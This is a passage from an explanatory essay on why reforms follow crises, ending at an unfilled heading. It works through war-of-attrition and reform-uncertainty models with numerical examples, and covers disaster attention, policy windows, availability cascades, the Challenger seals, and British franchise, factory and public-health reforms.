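Drazen and Grilli used a similar model to conclude that a country can be better off for having had a crisis. According to Campos and Nugent, the government in this model prints money until the groups agree on taxes, so inflation lasts as long as the dispute does. Higher inflation hurts each group more per year, but it also makes one of them concede sooner. If the benefit of ending the dispute sooner outweighs the extra harm, people are better off than they would have been with milder inflation that lasted longer.

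In the earlier example, the dispute never ends when inflation costs each group 9 a year, and losing 9 a year forever is equivalent to losing 9/0.05 = 180 at once. Suppose instead that inflation is severe and costs each group between 20 and 60 a year, as in the table. Averaged over all possible pairs of groups, inflation costs the two about 285 in total before one concedes, or about 143 each. The tax shares do not affect this average, because the winner saves whatever the loser pays above half. So before either group knows how much inflation will hurt it, both should prefer severe inflation to mild inflation.

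Drazen and Grilli's result is about expected welfare, so a crisis that makes groups better off on average can still leave the one that concedes worse off. A group that would lose 60 a year concedes immediately and pays 10 a year more in tax forever. The extra tax has a present value of 200, so the group would have preferred the mild inflation, which would have cost it 180.

The benefit of extra pain is also limited. If every possible loss in the example doubles again, to between 40 and 120 a year, the wait gets shorter but the average total cost is 288, almost the same as before. Drazen and Grilli found something similar for indexation, which delays reform and raises inflation but leaves expected welfare unchanged. Extra pain helps when it turns a problem that both sides can tolerate forever into one that at least one side will accept the cost of reform to end. If the groups could agree at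 the start, they would save the whole 285.

A group that expects to win might even welcome a crisis. *Engineering Crises*, a working paper on fiscal indiscipline, argues that people may vote for policies they know to be unsustainable because the adjustment to the resulting crisis will favour them. If so, conflict between groups helps cause the crisis as well as delaying reform.

### When people do not know whether they will win

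In the war of attrition, everyone knows that reform is good for the country, and each group knows how much delay costs it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, instead looked at people who do not know how a reform will affect them personally. In their main example, opening a country to imports helps some industries and shrinks others, and a worker in a shrinking industry cannot easily tell whether she will do well in a growing one.

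An example with 100 voters illustrates their argument. A proposed reform would give 51 voters 5 each and cost the other 49 voters 1 each, for a net gain of 51 × 5 − 49 × 1 = 206. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

Suppose, however, that only 49 of the winners know that they will win. The other 51 voters know that two of them will gain 5 and that 49 will lose 1, but they have no idea which two. Each of these 51 therefore expects

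(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −39/51 ≈ −0.76

They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 51 to 49. Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk, and everyone knows that a majority would be glad of the reform afterwards.

A crisis can change the vote by making the status quo worse. Suppose each of the 51 uncertain voters comes to lose 1 under the old policy, and the reform would end this loss. The reform's own gains and losses are unchanged, but these voters now compare an expected loss of 0.76 with a certain loss of 1, and vote for it. A loss of only 0.5 each under the old policy would not have changed any votes, so reform can look impossible for years while conditions steadily worsen, and then pass unanimously.

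In this model, reform needs either worse conditions or more information. If a trial or a good study identified just the two hidden winners, they would join the 49 and the reform would pass without a crisis. Gathering that information usually does less harm than letting conditions get worse.

Uncertainty can also make people vote for a reform they will regret. Fernandez and Rodrik give an example in which 10% of people know they will gain. The other 90% are uncertain, but they all vote yes because they would gain slightly on average. In the end, 70% of the population lose. Once a bad reform is in force, the losers find out who they are and can vote to repeal it. But when voters reject a good reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so they will reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo over time.

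Antonio Ciccone disputed this in a published comment on the paper. Workers in the trade model can stay in their old industry if moving turns out to be too expensive, so they can take the good outcomes and avoid some of the bad ones. This makes an uncertain reform more attractive. Ciccone showed that some workers who would reject trade reform if they knew their own prospects may support it in both votes when they are uncertain. The arithmetic in the 100-voter example is still correct, but whether uncertainty generally holds back reform depends on what people can do once they learn how the reform affects them.

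### Do the assumptions hold?

In Alesina and Drazen's model, each group knows how much the present situation hurts it and what it would pay to end it. Real groups are often wrong about this. Fernandez and Rodrik describe trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed all of these reforms against the wishes of business, which then became their strongest defender. Many of these companies had been resisting a reform that was good for them. They cannot have been holding out for a better share of a known cost, as in the war of attrition, but their resistance fits Fernandez and Rodrik's account well. However, the cases come from a list of successful reforms, and companies that went bankrupt because of a reform would not be among those later defending or criticizing it.

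Both models also assume that the reform is ready before the dispute begins and stays the same throughout. That is roughly true of Poincaré's programme, but not of the American drug law of 1938, whose most important clause nobody had proposed until after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. A crisis may let politicians put together a new package, combining the measures that the emergency requires with others they have long wanted. A model with one fixed reform can predict how long that reform will take to pass, but not what kind of reform a crisis will produce. Fernandez and Rodrik mention choosing among several reforms as an extension that they did not explore.

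A harder problem for these explanations is why the winners don't compensate the losers. If a reform makes the country richer, the winners should be able to do so and still come out ahead. In the example with 100 voters, the 51 winners gain 255 in total, and compensating the losers would take only 49. Fernandez and Rodrik answer that the winners may not keep a promise to pay. After the reform they are a majority, they know who they are, and they can vote to cancel the payments. The uncertain voters expect this, so the promise does not change their votes.

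That answer applies only to payments promised for later, not to payments made in advance. If the 49 people who know they will win each handed over 1 before the vote, the 51 uncertain voters would get about 0.96 each, enough to turn their expected loss of 0.76 into a gain of 0.2. The reform would pass without a crisis, and those who paid would still be 4 better off. So the obstacle is a lack of credible ways to pay, which a government could address, for instance by putting the money into a fund that later majorities cannot easily touch.

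The war of attrition has a similar weakness. Alesina and Drazen assume an unequal split that the groups cannot bargain over. If they agreed to an even split, both groups in the first example would avoid years of inflation. Perhaps they do not agree because a group that offers to compromise reveals that waiting hurts it, which encourages the other group to hold out for more. This explanation is plausible, but it is not part of the model, and without something like it the delay is hard to explain.

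Foreign governments can sometimes supply the compensation. Casella and Eichengreen studied how aid affects a country in a war of attrition. Aid lowers the taxes that the loser will have to pay, which makes conceding less painful. If donors announce it early and deliver it quickly, the groups that inflation hurts most concede sooner. If they announce it late, most of those groups have already conceded, or there were none to begin with. The remaining groups, which inflation hurts less, have a reason to wait for the money, and reform comes later than it would have without aid. Late offers are common because donors need time to agree. Germany, for example, received the Dawes Loan in 1924, after about five years of inflation.

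These models explain reform after a deterioration better than reform after a disaster. Inflation hurts the same groups that have to agree to end it, so as it worsens, holding out hurts them more. The elixir killed patients, and the makers of patent medicines, publishers and apple growers who were holding up the drug bill could have kept waiting with little harm to themselves. The Triangle fire killed garment workers, while the owners of other factories would have to pay for sprinklers and fire doors. Deaths like these can end a war of attrition only if they make delay harmful to the people causing it, through lost customers, lawsuits or lost votes.

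## Why would a disaster be needed to get a known danger attention?

A disaster can lead to reform even if it does not harm the opponents of reform. In January 2005, experts described the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action. That August, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, according to Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not directly protect the county. Katrina had made people think about levees, although it had not damaged any in California or changed who would pay to repair them.

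Political scientists attribute cases like this to limited attention, which makes it easy to put off dealing with a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Why prevention wins few votes

Healy and Malhotra studied whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They matched results from about 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. After adjusting for national swings, they compared each county with itself across elections so that its usual politics or weather would not distort the result.

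When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending came to about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented

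49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. With an interest rate of 4%, and benefits that wear out by 6% a year, the total comes to about $15. These are averages, and officials presumably paid for the most urgent projects first, so an extra dollar would achieve less. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure, though even $1.60 is more than the dollar spent.

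Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters did not reward preparedness spending. Relief won about as many votes when it came early in a president's term as when it came just before the election, so voters were not forgetting it. Projects that began and ended within one term earned no more votes than longer ones, so the problem was not that a later president got the credit. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and ignored grants for things like clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending also goes to collective projects rather than to individuals.

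Alternatively, voters may value prevention but never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. They also asked people to judge hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with about 75% of all referendums.

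Both studies may be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, while few real voters hear about a levee that held. But survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and some evidence from real elections is less encouraging. According to *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, members of Congress whose districts had suffered a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation, and those who changed tended to lose votes at the next elections.

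Politicians may have other reasons to avoid prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a model in which voters cannot see politicians' motives, and as a result even fully rational voters keep re-electing people who they know spend too little on prevention. Magontier (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, adds that protective work can reveal a place's hidden dangers. For example, raising a town's roads can show people that the town floods.

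An ordinary disaster does not seem to change this. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage received more relief but no significant increase in preparedness spending. Katrina got an exceptional amount of attention.

### How warning signs become normal

Organisations can also neglect dangers that their own experts have studied for years. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found hot gas damage on these seals after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) called what happened at NASA the "normalization of deviance", in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept what outsiders would find alarming.

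The shuttle's original design allowed for no damage to the joint. When engineers first found some, they analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle fly again. After the shuttle returned safely, they judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted, instead of against the design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA's record of past flights to an elastic waistband, because it kept expanding to fit larger faults.

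In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the evidence looked harmless at the time. After a flight with damaged seals, the next flight often had little or no damage, which suggested the latest fix had worked. Damage also became so common that engineers took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as expected. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first seal and reached the backup. Engineers thought Florida was unlikely to be that cold again, so they put off the temperature tests. A year later, on the eve of another cold launch, some of them warned against flying. They did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

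People can act on a warning without a disaster if its meaning is clear enough. NASA, for example, stopped flights to repair a cracked fuel duct because a crack there could obviously destroy the shuttle. The evidence about the seals was ambiguous, and managers under pressure to meet a launch schedule had little reason to stop and resolve it. The explosion resolved the ambiguity, but only for the seals. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting damage from pieces of insulating foam.

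However, Vaughan's two cases were chosen because they ended in disaster. Every shuttle mission had many small faults, and most of the ones engineers accepted never destroyed anything.

### Long stability, then sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A government cannot discuss everything, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of specialists in agencies, committees and industry. The specialists usually agree on the basics and make only small adjustments. When a subject attracts wider attention, outsiders with a less favourable view of it get involved, and the specialists lose control of the policy.

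Limited attention could produce this pattern. Suppose a problem gets worse by one unit a year, and officials notice it only when policy is ten units out of date. They do nothing for nine years and then make a change of ten units. A historian would see a reform that followed a crisis, although the problem worsened no more in the tenth year than in any other. A disaster in the fourth year might have made officials notice sooner.

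One of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases was American nuclear power, which lost its favourable public image during the 1970s. Utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The change therefore began before the disaster that people often blame for it. Baumgartner and Jones's theory explains why change comes in bursts, but it is less helpful for predicting when. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theory counts court rulings and political developments, as well as disasters, among the shocks that can start a burst of change.

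### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more detailed account in 1984, based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three separate streams of activity. In the first, officials notice some problems and not others. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the national mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

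Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year there is a 20% chance that officials recognise a problem, a 50% chance that someone has a workable proposal and a 30% chance that the politics are favourable. If the three are independent, the chance of a window is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%

A disaster that forces everyone to recognise the problem raises the chance of a window to 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, five times as high, but 85% of such disasters would still not open one. If reformers always kept a proposal ready, the chance after a disaster would double to 30%, which supports Friedman's argument for developing ideas in advance. A real disaster would probably also change the politics, so the streams are less independent than this calculation assumes.

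Kingdon thought a policy window could open without a disaster. Some open on a schedule, for instance when a new president takes office or an old law comes up for renewal. He also applied the term "focusing event" loosely, to powerful symbols and even to a policymaker's personal experience.

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) defined a "focusing event" in terms that researchers could measure. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must be concentrated on a place or a group of people. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. The timing matters because companies and agencies that hear of a danger first can decide how to present it, or whether to mention it.

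Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold people's attention. He also found that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event often isn't enough, and that policy windows tend to open after several similar ones. They argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because it spread over months, harmed people everywhere and did not surprise the experts. Still, sudden news can have much the same effect as a sudden event. Thalidomide would not qualify by the same standard either, but Congress acted within three months of Americans suddenly learning about it.

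### Fears that spread because others voice them

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007, first published in 1999) describes how this habit can reinforce itself. When one person voices a fear, listeners find the danger easier to imagine and so think it more likely. Some of them repeat the fear. Others then hear it from several people and take the agreement as evidence, even if all those people got it from the same source. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous.

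One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, and national news outlets covered the story heavily that autumn. By 1980, 80% of Americans polled wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress created a $1.6 billion fund, known as Superfund, to clean them up.

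Kuran and Sunstein doubted that the evidence had ever shown a serious danger to the residents, but the Environmental Protection Agency has claimed that 56% of the children born there between 1974 and 1978 had birth defects. Most of the people who became alarmed had no way to check how serious the danger was. A cascade can therefore draw attention to a real danger that officials have neglected, or to one that hardly exists.

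### How long attention lasts

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) studied Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. He counted *New York Times* articles month by month and found that coverage of a disaster had fallen to nothing after three years. Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings also fell, from 52 in the Congress sitting at the time of the accident to three in the one that began eight years later.

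Public opinion can shift within weeks of a disaster. A month before Three Mile Island, 57% of Americans polled favoured building more nuclear power plants and 30% opposed it. A month after the accident, 46% favoured it and 45% opposed it. These polls don't show how long the change lasted.

Even people who have lived through a disaster can soon give the danger less attention. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The first survey let people choose two priorities, so the real decline was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

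Three years is not long to pass a difficult law. Congress took six years after the panic of 1907 to create the Federal Reserve, so headlines about the panic cannot have sustained support for the bill until it passed. Reformers can prolong an opportunity for change by using it to create a body that will keep working after the newspapers lose interest. After the Triangle fire, New York created a commission that spent years holding hearings and drafting laws.

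### How this differs from a conflict over costs

If reform is a war of attrition, it should come when delay starts to hurt the people blocking it. An explanation based on attention predicts instead that an event's vividness matters more than the harm it does, and that people who have a proposal ready will get it adopted.

There is good evidence that vividness affects coverage and public opinion. Three Mile Island injured nobody, yet support for new reactors fell by 11 points. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the *New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than Kahn would have expected from the amount of oil spilled. Harms that build up slowly, such as industrial emissions, are less memorable, and *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation* (Wilson and Fuchs, 2009) notes that people tend to underestimate them. This may be one reason why gradual deterioration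 can get less attention than a disaster even when it does more damage.

In a cleaner test, published in 2007, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used about 5,000 natural disasters around the world to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the harm itself. The United States was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or at another busy time for news. The Olympics don't change how much help victims need, so the news coverage itself must have mattered. However, sending relief is much easier than passing a reform.

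Evidence about policy is more mixed. A study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States found that policy change depended on deaths as well as media coverage, according to Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020). Members of Congress were on average less likely to vote for bills tied to Kahn's five shocks than for other environmental bills. Galanis et al. (2026) argue that climate disasters can focus people's beliefs while making governments produce less policy.

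The prediction about prepared proposals fits some cases. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for fourteen years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But the spill also damaged the oil industry's reputation, which gave companies more to lose by continuing to resist, so a war of attrition could explain the act too. American drug law fits less well, since Congress added the most important clause of the 1938 act only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Officials who know a subject well can apparently write a new proposal while the window is open.

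California's levees are a better test, because Katrina changed what Californians were thinking about without changing their costs. In many other cases both explanations apply, because attention can raise the cost of delay for the people blocking a reform.

### Who makes an event famous?

Organised groups often deliberately create the attention that a disaster receives. Kuran and Sunstein call the people who do this "availability entrepreneurs". Wilson and Fuchs describe campaigns in which a group seizes on a triggering event and publicises it until a wider movement forms and demands action. Environmental groups, businesses, journalists and governments have all run such campaigns. Senator Kefauver did much the same when he alerted the press to thalidomide, hoping to revive his drug bill.

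If organised groups decide which disasters become famous, their strength may be the real cause of reform. A group that can make a disaster famous might have won without one. Wilson and Fuchs, who think these campaigns do more good than harm, include one that began with a book, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, rather than a disaster. That campaign led to a ban on the pesticide DDT.

The history of American drug law suggests that organisation isn't the whole explanation. The FDA and its allies had publicised deaths and injuries from other products for four years without getting a law. They had not suddenly become much stronger when the elixir began killing people in 1937, so the disaster itself must have made a difference.

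Attention can also fail to bring reform when both sides are well organised. School shootings in the United States get heavy coverage but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on divisive subjects each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, which leaves less room for other accounts. By contrast, the makers of Elixir Sulfanilamide had no comparable movement to defend the sale of untested medicines.

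## Do people win reform when conditions worsen or when their power grows?

A group can suffer for decades without being able to make its rulers respond, and it can win a reform in a fairly good year because it has gained members, money or allies, or because its rulers have become afraid of it. Worsening conditions and growing power are easy to confuse, since people who have just gained power tend to use it to complain about how bad things are.

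Britain between about 1780 and 1870 helps to separate the effect of worsening conditions from that of growing power. Conditions for workers were bad for most of that time, but Parliament passed its main reforms at scattered dates, in both hard years and better ones.

### Growth without higher wages

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Meanwhile, profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book, just as the long stagnation of wages was ending.

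| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in real wages, a year | Reforms discussed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | None |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | None |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | Franchise 1832, factories 1833 and 1847, public health 1848, London's sewers 1858 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | Franchise 1867 |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts agrees with Allen that output grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Gregory Clark thinks workers gained more than capitalists did, though Allen rejects the figures behind this. Allen's numbers place the worst squeeze before all six reforms. The acts of 1832 and 1833 came soon after it, but the other four came after wages had begun to rise.

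The danger of living in towns mattered as well as wages. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest towns was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local politics, in which ratepayers refused to pay for things like drains. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, pointed out that the estimate for the 1830s came entirely from Glasgow, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. Records for young children are better. Of every 1,000 children in Liverpool who reached their first birthday, 301 died before their fifth in 1838–44, 346 in 1845–50 and 303 in the 1860s. Death rates at these ages also rose in remote parts of Devon, which Davenport attributes partly to a deadlier form of scarlet fever. Szreter and Mooney (2021), in *Scarlet fever and nineteenth‐century mortality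 trends*, replied that the evidence for this was weak and inconclusive.

The two sides disagree more about what caused reform than about how bad the towns were. In Davenport's figures, the death rate of young children stayed high for a generation and fell in every large town only after 1870. Because the danger lasted so long, it cannot by itself explain why Parliament acted when it did.

### The timing of six reforms

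Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote. Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. The Great Reform Act moved seats from places like Dunwich to the industrial cities and the counties, and gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth £10 a year. The electorate grew to between 4% and 6% of the population, but few workers qualified. The act followed thirty years of flat wages and the collapse of the Tory government in November 1830, which brought in the Whigs, a party of aristocrats who had wanted limited reform for years.

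The 1833 Factory Act kept children under nine out of most textile mills and limited those under 13 to nine hours' work a day. Unlike earlier acts, it created inspectors to enforce its rules. Child labour in the mills was not new, but a campaign for a ten-hour day had grown quickly in the northern textile towns since 1830. Parliament gave the campaigners less than they wanted.

British mill workers won a ten-hour limit on the working day for women and teenagers in 1847, though most of the workers still could not vote. Their own campaign helped, but so did a quarrel between landowners and manufacturers. The Conservatives had split the year before over repealing the Corn Laws, which protected landowners from imported grain, and many landowners who had lost that fight now voted to restrict the manufacturers who had won it. A slump also helped, because mills already running short hours had less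 to lose.

Cholera first reached Britain in 1831 and killed tens of thousands. The government set up temporary boards of health, then let them lapse. Parliament passed the Public Health Act in August 1848, sixteen years after that epidemic ended. Cholera was crossing Europe again but had not yet taken hold in Britain, where most victims of the second epidemic died the following year. By the time the act passed, Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant, had published a famous report on the filth of the towns, and a national association had spent several years lobbying for a law. Fear of cholera probably helped them. That fear was large compared with the number of deaths, since Davenport notes that the epidemics had little effect on the population as a whole. The act was weak, mostly allowing towns to create health boards and forcing them to do so only where death rates were very high.

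London waited longer for its sewers. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1849 and more than 10,000 in 1854. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette had drawn up a plan by 1856, but officials argued over the cost and over where the sewage should go. Then, in June 1858, hot weather caused the Great Stink, when the polluted Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly bear the rooms overlooking it. By early August they had allowed London's public works board to borrow £3 million and start building, though there was no cholera epidemic that summer. The Great Stink fits the war of attrition better than the deaths do, because it made delay unpleasant for the people responsible for the delay.

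Rising incomes also mattered, because towns had to pay for reform. According to the economist Jonathan Chapman, local authorities accounted for over 41% of public spending by 1890, and much of the money went on water and sewers. Mortality in Britain fell by almost 20% between 1851 and 1900.

The clearest evidence against misery as the main cause of reform comes from the extension of the vote in Britain. In 1842, during one of the worst depressions of the century, a working-class movement called the Chartists presented a petition with more than three million signatures, asking for votes for all men. The House of Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners. Parliament gave the vote to many urban workers in 1867, after real wages had been rising for about 25 years. By then the reformers had two national organisations, and a banned meeting in London's Hyde Park in July 1866 had turned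 into a riot. There had also been a sharp business downturn, so hardship played some part, but workers had been poorer in 1842, when the petition failed.

### A promise that rulers cannot make credible

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich gave poor people the vote to avoid a revolution, even though this tends to mean higher taxes on the rich. Promising the poor payments would not have been enough to keep them calm, because they are dangerous only now and then, when a slump, a war or a wave of protest brings them together. The poor know that the rich can stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so it guarantees future payments.

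To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the other 20% earn 300, so the average is 100. The government can tax incomes at up to 40% and share the money equally. At a higher rate, people would move their work out of the taxed economy. If the poor controlled the government, each would keep 30 after tax and receive 40 from the shared revenue, for a total of 70. If they revolted, they would seize everything but destroy 52% of it, leaving each of them with 48/0.8 = 60 a year. They would therefore prefer a revolution to their present 50, but they would prefer democracy to both.

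Now suppose the rich offer to pay the full 70 whenever a revolution is possible and nothing extra in other years. Let q be the chance that a revolution is possible in any given year, and suppose people value next year's income at 95% of this year's. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 20 if it starts now and 19 if it starts next year. A revolution is worth 20 × 60 = 1,200 to each poor person, and the offer is worth

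70 + 19 × (50 + 20q)

If a revolution is possible in one year out of ten, the offer is worth 1,058, so the poor reject it and the rich have to extend the vote to avoid losing everything. If a revolution is possible in six years out of ten, the offer is worth 1,248, and the rich can stay in power by paying. The poor accept the offer once q, the share of years in which a revolution is possible, is above about 0.47.

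So a working class that is always well organised is less likely to win the vote than one that is strong only briefly. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. The example fits imperfectly, because German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from the 1870s. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that landlords controlled voting in the countryside and that parliament could not appoint ministers. South Korea and Taiwan may be better examples. Both governments feared communism around 1950 and gave land to poor farmers, but neither became a democracy until decades later.

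In this model, reform comes when inequality gives the poor a reason to revolt and they also, for a while, have the power to do so. If the poor earned 65 and the rich 240, the poor would have no reason to join a revolution that left each of them with 60 a year. If a revolution would destroy 70% of the economy, each poor person would end up with 37.5, so people earning 50 would not revolt, however unfair they thought their situation.

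The model fits the 1867 act better than the 1832 one. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that giving the vote to only a minority of the poor would guarantee them nothing, because they still couldn't outvote the rich. In 1832 Parliament mostly enfranchised the middle class, but the 1867 act made workers a majority of voters in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. However, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, concluded that democracy has no consistent effect on inequality.

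Some historians instead attribute the 1867 Reform Act to party competition. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one himself, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the act added far more voters in the towns, where the party was weak, than in the countryside. But Disraeli may have hoped to win and miscalculated. The model also leaves out votes for women. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution and succeeded mostly because values changed.

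### Did riots help to pass the 1832 act?

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines. Riots spread along the roads of southern and eastern England and continued until the following spring. The Swing riots were named after the mythical Captain Swing, whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. Britain held a general election just before the riots peaked and another between April and June 1831. The second was in effect a referendum on the reform bill.

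*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses this timing to test whether fear of revolution won votes for reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, then checked whether pro-reform candidates gained more where there had been more riots. Across England, the reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. After adjusting for earlier support for the Whigs, the type of constituency and the local economy, they found that each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. In the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least 12), the share was 5.2 points higher than in the quarter with one or none. They say the riots explain about half of the national increase, although 5.2 points out of 13.7 is nearer two fifths.

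The riots did not predict the results of the 1826, 1830 or 1835 elections, as they should have if the places with many riots were turning towards reform anyway. Riots between 50 and 75 km away made no clear difference, which suggests that people reacted to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

Aidt and Franck also tried to isolate the effect of the riots by predicting the number in each constituency from its walking time to Sevenoaks, the village where they began. This gave an effect about five times as large. With an average of 9.5 riots per constituency, it implies that the reformers would have lost seats in 1831 without the riots. The smaller estimate is safer, because places farther from Sevenoaks are also farther from the south-east of England. When Aidt and Franck accounted for latitude and longitude, walking time predicted the location of the riots much less well.

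The rioters were campaigning for higher wages and fewer machines, not for the vote, and no union organised them. The Whig government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Their violence seems to have helped shopkeepers and other townsmen win the reform of 1832, which left farm labourers without the vote.

Fear seems to have mattered less inside Parliament. In March 1831 the bill survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that rural riots had no influence on how members voted. Violence in the towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Members whose counties would gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. Because the majority was a single vote, any of these influences could have decided the result.

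*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) argues that the Swing riots made landowners want better policing rather than want to make concessions. England had few professional police because the gentry feared that the king would use them against Parliament. A stronger police force would be less of a threat if reform gave taxpayers control over the government. After 1835 the law required towns to set up police forces but let each town decide how much to spend on them. Towns within 10 km of a Swing riot spent about 35% more per person than other towns. The sample has few towns, so the difference could be partly due to chance. It also shows only that people who had lived near riots wanted police, and they could also have wanted to make a concession.

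Investors do seem to have feared a revolution. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the act and fell as soon as it passed. Fear may also cross borders. Sweden's conservatives had resisted full democracy for years but conceded it in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and during a wave of protests at home. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, presents similar evidence from other European countries and from Africa.

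### Misery, hope and organisation

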